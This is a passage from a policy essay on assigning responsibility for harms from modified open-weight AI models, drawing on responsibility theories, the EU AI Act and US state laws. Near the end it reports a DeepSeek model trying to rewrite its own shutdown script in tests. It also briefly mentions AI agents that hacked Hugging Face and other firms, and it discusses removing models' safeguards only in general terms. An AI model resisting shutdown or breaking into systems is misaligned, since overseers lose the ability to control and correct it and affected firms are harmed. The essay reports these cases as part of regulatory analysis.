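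The bank isn't in the table, but it has both capacity and control over the transfer. Under Young's model, the bank would have a duty only if it contributed to the process that makes these frauds possible, and under Floridi's, only if it belonged to the network that caused them. A plan to prevent fraud should include the bank even if it had nothing to do with the AI model. Miller's list is better here because it doesn't require any contribution.

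The clinic case has no redistributor. Under all the rules, the software firm should test and repair the model, and the clinic should check the assistant's answers. The rules differ on the patient's responsibility. Young would give her some because she has the strongest interest in a safer assistant, whereas Buytaert assigns users responsibility only for deliberate misuse. If she is well enough, she could help the clinic protect other patients by telling it what the assistant said. But the clinic should also look for dangerous answers itself, because someone in hospital with internal bleeding can't be expected to report a software fault.

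Duties are easiest to assign to businesses because they are usually paid for what they control, so their contribution, benefit and capacity all count towards the same duty. Volunteers often have some of these without the others.

### A volunteer with great influence

Suppose the volunteer in the fraud case runs one of the few accounts that produce a large share of all compressed copies. He converts 300 models a month, earns nothing from it, and can't afford much. He has full control over what he uploads and more influence than almost any other hobbyist. Under Young's considerations, he has a lot of responsibility because of his power, but less than he would if he had more privilege. Under a rule based on fault, he has no responsibility because he has done nothing wrong.

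Part of the conflict disappears if the person who carries out a precaution doesn't have to pay for it. If the platform paid for the safety tests and supplied a program that ran them and copied the original warnings, the volunteer would only have to switch the program on. A volunteer who refused could no longer use lack of money as an excuse.

It is harder to say whether he should stop converting models that have had their safeguards removed. Stopping would cost him little money, but he would give up work he may believe in, and some security researchers rely on those models. His influence alone doesn't seem enough to oblige him to stop. If he learns that fraudsters are using a particular model, he has a much stronger reason to withdraw his copy.

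A platform already decides what files it will host and on what terms, so it can also ask volunteers for a description and an automatic test. Some volunteers would object to being given any tasks, but this is a small addition, provided that an honest answer such as "I don't know what this model was trained on" doesn't lead to removal.

### Burdens on careful people

A rule based on capacity can punish people for becoming capable. A modifier who learns to test models may find that everyone expects him to test theirs, and a platform with a large moderation team invites complaints about every file it misses. Those who never learn to test or never hire moderators can say that they lack the skill or the staff.

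Duties could depend on the abilities that people could easily acquire as well as the ones they have. Van de Poel and Sand accept that people may sometimes have to acquire control they lack. A wealthy platform could hire moderators, so having none doesn't excuse it from moderating. There should also be a limit to what anyone has to do for free, or the most conscientious volunteers will eventually give up.

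Floridi admits that default responsibility has a similar problem. A reckless third cyclist can force a careful rider to leave the pair, just as reckless drivers stay safe because other people leave them room. He replies that we can still blame the reckless person individually, change the incentives, or rely on pressure from the others, such as the first two cyclists complaining to the third about the fine. This pressure works less well on a site where someone who modifies models can abandon one account and open another.

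Floridi also notes that a successful executive can challenge a bad decision or resign more easily than a young employee. A laboratory's chief scientist therefore has less excuse than a junior engineer for staying silent about a dangerous release.

### Too much caution

If everyone is fully responsible for whatever a network produces, some people will leave the network. Floridi compares them to villagers who never use the common land for fear of being held responsible for its ruin. Suppose 100 hobbyists publish modified models, and 60 of them carefully test and describe their work. If the platform announces it will hold each of them fully responsible for any later fraud, the 60 careful ones may be the first to stop. If all 60 did, the only new models would come from the careless hobbyists.

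Floridi suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, with insurance as an economic example. Insurance might suit the chat firm but few hobbyists. For hobbyists, a platform could promise not to hold anyone who completes a short list of precautions responsible for later misuse. This would probably keep most careful hobbyists. It would also make default responsibility much more like the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, which may be an improvement.

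Kiener defends a milder default, under which people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck isn't to blame, but he still owes the parents an explanation. Likewise, the software firm, the clinic and probably the laboratory all owe the patient an explanation, even if each took reasonable care. Having to explain a fine-tune is much less frightening than having to pay for everything that follows from it, but anyone who expects a lawsuit may still refuse to say much.

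Kiener thinks AI tends to leave us with too many responsible people. It is impractical to demand answers from all of them and arbitrary to pick out a few. The Dutch rulings offer a partial solution. Investigators can begin with whoever can correct the problem most easily, which is a good reason to start with the clinic and the software firm. The laboratory still owes an answer, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for it before someone repairs the assistant.

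### Duties that nobody coordinates

In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks makes two complaints about Miller's theory as it applies to states. A state that caused another's suffering may end up with no duty to relieve it, and no international mechanism ensures that the responsible states act. The first is easier to answer in the clinic case, because the clinic can repair the assistant now and make a careless supplier pay later. The second applies to every rule in the table, because a rule can identify who should act but doesn't ensure that they do.

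Sharing a duty can even make it less likely that anyone carries it out. Suppose someone needs to warn other clinics about the faulty assistant, and one person given the job would have a 90% chance of doing it. If five participants share the job instead, each might expect the others to do it and have only a 30% chance of acting. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do nothing is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The clinics then have about an 83% chance of getting a warning, compared with 90% when one person has the job.

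A natural reply is that the participants' first duty is to create a coordinator. It could collect reports about models that have lost their safeguards, warn the businesses that use them, and keep a public list of who has agreed to do what. Apel's idea that people share responsibility for assigning problems to someone supports this. So does Young's point about collective ability, since it is easier to use an existing organisation than to found a new one.

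Creating a coordinator is also a joint duty that nobody is coordinating. Proposing a coordinator is still a workable answer, but only because starting is much easier than preventing all misuse. A single platform can open an address for reports and assign an employee to read them without waiting for anyone's agreement. Other participants then have a definite and fairly small duty to answer when that employee writes to them.

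Kiener's work suggests that volunteering matters because a platform that has publicly taken on the task can't complain that critics are being arbitrary when they hold it answerable rather than another platform. A large platform is the obvious candidate, because it is already in contact with uploaders and can see which models people download.

A platform would be an imperfect coordinator because it may be reluctant to publicise faults in its most popular models and has no authority over rival sites or copies on private disks. Developers and other platforms could reduce these problems by sharing the cost and appointing someone independent to run the service. If no one volunteers, the companies that could most easily have started the service deserve more blame than the hobbyists do. In that case, a legislature would also have good reason to appoint a coordinator.

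## How current law assigns the duties

People can sue only after someone has been hurt, but regulation can require precautions in advance, and regulators can fine a company for skipping them even if no harm follows. So far, legislators have put most of these duties on the companies that train the largest models, and hardly any on the people who modify, compress or host them.

### Model providers in the EU

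The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products people build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data takes about that many operations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

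The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

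Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and the last. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, and offer it free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also exclude models whose licences limit use to research or require firms with many users to get a separate licence.

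The Commission reasons that open models are already transparent. That is true for researchers, who can examine the weights themselves, but this transparency helps the software firm in the clinic case much less, because the weights don't show that ordinary fine-tuning may remove the model's caution about medicines. The duty to explain a model's limits might have helped the firm, but open-source providers don't have that duty.

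The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable. The provider then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Some very capable open-weight models fall below this threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply those two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the threshold.

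Even for models above the threshold, the extra duties have little to do with the two hypothetical cases, because a single romance fraud or bad answer about a painkiller is not on the scale of the risks they address. The code of practice that accompanies the Act focuses on four systemic risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

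Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

Suppose the base model in the clinic case has 8 billion parameters, and the laboratory trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives:

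6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The software firm fine-tunes the model on 5,000 replies of about 400 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 6 million tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 6 million ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is more than 800,000 times the compute needed for the firm's fine-tune. A high-end chip running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tune in 12 minutes but take 19 years to reach the threshold.

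The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier who retrains the whole model reaches the threshold only by training on a third as much text as the original developer used, which here is 5 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 1/16,000 of that, to try to restore dangerous biology knowledge. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and even 1% would be only about 1/33 of the threshold.

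If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The software firm would still use less than a hundred-thousandth of the lower threshold.

A few companies probably exceed the threshold. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's open-weight models. One of its executives said in 2026 that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, or about nine times the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications qualify now, and expects more to qualify as modifiers use more computing.

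The threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of danger. Some programs remove a model's refusals by editing the weights directly, with hardly any training. Changes that take little computing can also make a model much more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites research in which most of the improvements studied raised test scores more than training with five times as much computing would have.

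The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that somebody who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model has significantly changed its risk. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions only the one-third test. One reason the guidelines give for that test is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This suggests that the original provider should plan for smaller ones, including the removal of refusals.

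A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the changes and the new training data. For a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the extra duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrections, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can use these powers wherever the provider is based, and can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

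The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. The channel for these firms could become something like the coordinator needed when duties are shared. But the enforcement team has only 38 people, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). They might keep up with a few hundred large models but could not follow the three million on Hugging Face.

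The most prominent cases so far involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which are best known for closed models. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the European Commission was studying the two companies' answers about AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

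*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. A recall of an open-weight model would not reach the copies other people already hold.

Providers have until August 2027 to make models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

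The AI Omnibus, an amending law, has since changed the rules for AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that from 2 December 2026 the law bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. "Nudify" apps are an obvious target, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an adapter that someone merely uploads, because an adapter is not a complete system. The law also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

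### State and federal law in the United States

California came close to making developers responsible for derivatives of their models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither these models nor their derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned derivative unless the modifier spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, in which case the modifier would have become responsible instead.

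The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size and cost could overlook smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and mostly requires disclosure. It keeps the limit of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model before release. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation.

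SB 53 applies to both open-weight and closed releases, but it has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and both invented cases fall far below that threshold. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed about thirty times as much training compute for the law to cover it.

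New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is broadly similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

There is no comparable federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. A site that hosts an adapter for making such images has no equivalent duty to remove the adapter.

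A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that this use is often hard to track. They also concluded that Chinese developers had copied abilities from American models, that China promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on it, and that the models' security risks are growing.

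The committees' main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised Qwen models include an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer messages a day. It found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

The report also describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, this was a real attack involving an open-weight developer's model, and Booz Allen's examples included none. But DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, so the attacker may not have downloaded one.

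*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations. The committees want an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic tests of Chinese ones, and a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose a sourcing standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product.

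The bill of materials would be the most useful of these for the clinic, which may not know whose model it is using. It would help even more if it described what each modifier had changed. A model's country of origin matters much less here, since the software firm could have removed an American model's caution just as easily.

### Export controls and bans

Some of the debate is about stopping powerful models from crossing borders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later withdrew the measure.

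The order could take effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the only copies. That is impossible with published weights, but Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. A government could, for example, require a licence before publication or restrict the chips needed to train the next model. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

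According to *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), banning American companies from publishing open-weight models would be fairly easy, but would leave foreign models as the only new ones to download. A ban on downloading foreign models would be much harder to enforce against individuals, though companies and platforms would probably comply.

Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts think China may tighten the rules on its own models because some, such as GLM-5.2, are now so capable. Such restrictions would reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than anything the United States could do alone.

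### Three ways to deal with modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares three ways a government could address the risks of modifying AI models: regulate the modifiers directly, make the original developers limit those risks, or rely on other tools, such as guidance and negligence law.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against the person who made a model more dangerous, but it would also apply to a huge and varied group, including many people who could not afford to comply. The paper therefore proposes to regulate a modifier only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register, then show that the risk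 is still acceptable or that they have reduced it.

This is a better test than the amount of computing, because it covers the removal of refusals, which takes little computing. Many of the thousand or so accounts that publish models with their safeguards removed would have to register if their base models were regulated, though an authority might struggle to find the owners. The hobbyist in the fraud case could argue that he changed how his villains behave and left the safeguards alone. The software firm removed its model's caution by accident, so it would probably have no legal duty unless the laboratory had warned that this could happen.

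The second approach involves far fewer companies, and they have more money. But many possible duties, such as monitoring modifiers or checking who they are, are impractical once the weights are public. A developer could still test likely modifications before release, leave a margin of safety, and say which changes are dangerous, but the authority would have no power over a modifier who ignored that advice. A company might even set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

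Guidance that modifiers should update the documentation and report incidents would be quick and cheap to issue, but many modifiers would never read it. Anyone suing for negligence would face the same difficulties with proof as the fraud victim and the patient.

The paper recommends issuing guidance now, including modification risks in any new rules for developers, and watching for harm before regulating modifiers. This order is sensible, but the last step depends on evidence that hardly anyone collects, and the paper found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce". If investigators rarely check whether somebody modified a model, a government could wait for years without learning whether it needs to act. A duty to investigate and record the model involved in serious incidents would have to come first.

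Governments can also ban narrow kinds of modification. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. A ban like this is much easier to justify than a general rule for modifiers, because such models have no lawful use.

### Tiered release and the case against restriction

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that how openly a developer releases an advanced model should depend on evidence that the model is safe. A developer might give some models only to approved researchers, offer others through its own servers, and publish the weights of those that pass safety tests. The paper points out that a company can now publish a model after hardly any testing, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

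DeepSeek adopted a version of this policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will require separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights. The two decisions should differ because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's filters. In outside tests in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with those filters and in 40% without them.

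DeepSeek's policy is voluntary, and the company judges its own models. A law could require the same two decisions and have an independent reviewer check the second, at least for the few models more capable than anything already public.

The case against restriction is strongest when a rule would cover many ordinary models. Such a rule would harm research, privacy and competition but add very little safety, since people could download similar models elsewhere. It can also make other countries more dependent on a few suppliers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that the June order against Anthropic made Chinese open-weight models more attractive to European firms, because no foreign government can switch off a model that a firm runs on its own machines.

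These arguments are weaker against a short delay for the most capable models. A firm that already has a good model loses little by waiting three months for a better one. But a delay in one country helps only until a developer in another publishes an equally capable model, so the rule would work much better if the United States, China and the EU all adopted it.

### Which roles have a legal duty

The table lists the main rules that require someone to act before harm occurs or to respond to a complaint. It leaves out the general duty of care and the liability rules for defective products.

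| Role | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documentation and copyright rules, with testing and risk reduction for systemic-risk models | Disclosure and incident reports for the largest developers in California, and soon New York |
| Modifier | None under the AI Act in almost all cases | No general duty |
| Redistributor | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Host | Must act on reports of illegal content | Must remove intimate images after a complaint |
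| Application builder | Must disclose and mark AI output, and may not offer banned systems | Some state rules, such as California's for companion chatbots |
| User | Criminal law | Criminal law |

In Europe, the host's duty comes from the Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms, which does not require them to check everything people upload. Under the AI Act, the provider is the person who uploads a model, not the platform that stores it.

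Application builders have more duties than modifiers, but most of those duties protect their customers. California requires builders of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human when a user could be misled, but this doesn't protect a stranger who receives love letters that a customer copied from the chatbot. The EU requires builders to mark generated text so that software can detect it, which could help a dating site identify such letters if the mark survived copying.

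The software firm in the clinic case may have stricter duties if it sells its model for a medical purpose. European medical device law requires manufacturers to assess safety and report serious incidents. The firm may fall outside those rules if it describes the model as a general assistant for patients' everyday questions.

### Developers abroad

The AI Act applies to foreign developers who put a model on the EU market, and they must generally have a representative there. Developers covered by the open-source exemption do not need one, so the authorities may have nobody in the EU to contact. Collecting a fine is also difficult if the developer has no property or customers in Europe.

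A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding its model from the EU. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the provider. The firm might then have to summarise the model's training data using information that only the developer has, so it would do better to choose another model.

American states also have trouble enforcing their laws against foreign developers. A Chinese laboratory can publish a model without having an office in California, and a fine has little effect on a company that earns nothing there. The American companies that use foreign models are much easier to regulate, which may be why the House report concentrates on what they buy and install.

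### Duties with no legal owner

Current law assigns several useful precautions to no one. No general rule requires the hobbyist to describe what his fine-tune changed, or the volunteer to copy that description to the compressed version. The chat firm must disclose that its product is AI, but no AI-specific rule requires it to look for a customer who is courting thirty people at once. Negligence law might eventually penalise some of these omissions, though usually not when the victim has lost only money.

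The same is true after someone discovers a fault. If the laboratory learns that ordinary fine-tuning removes its model's caution about medicines, the AI Act doesn't require it to look for the affected derivatives. The platform doesn't have to warn the people who downloaded them, and it usually knows at most which accounts did. The software firm could report the problem through the AI Office's new channel, but the firm would have to notice it first, and no one is required to pass the report on to the clinics.
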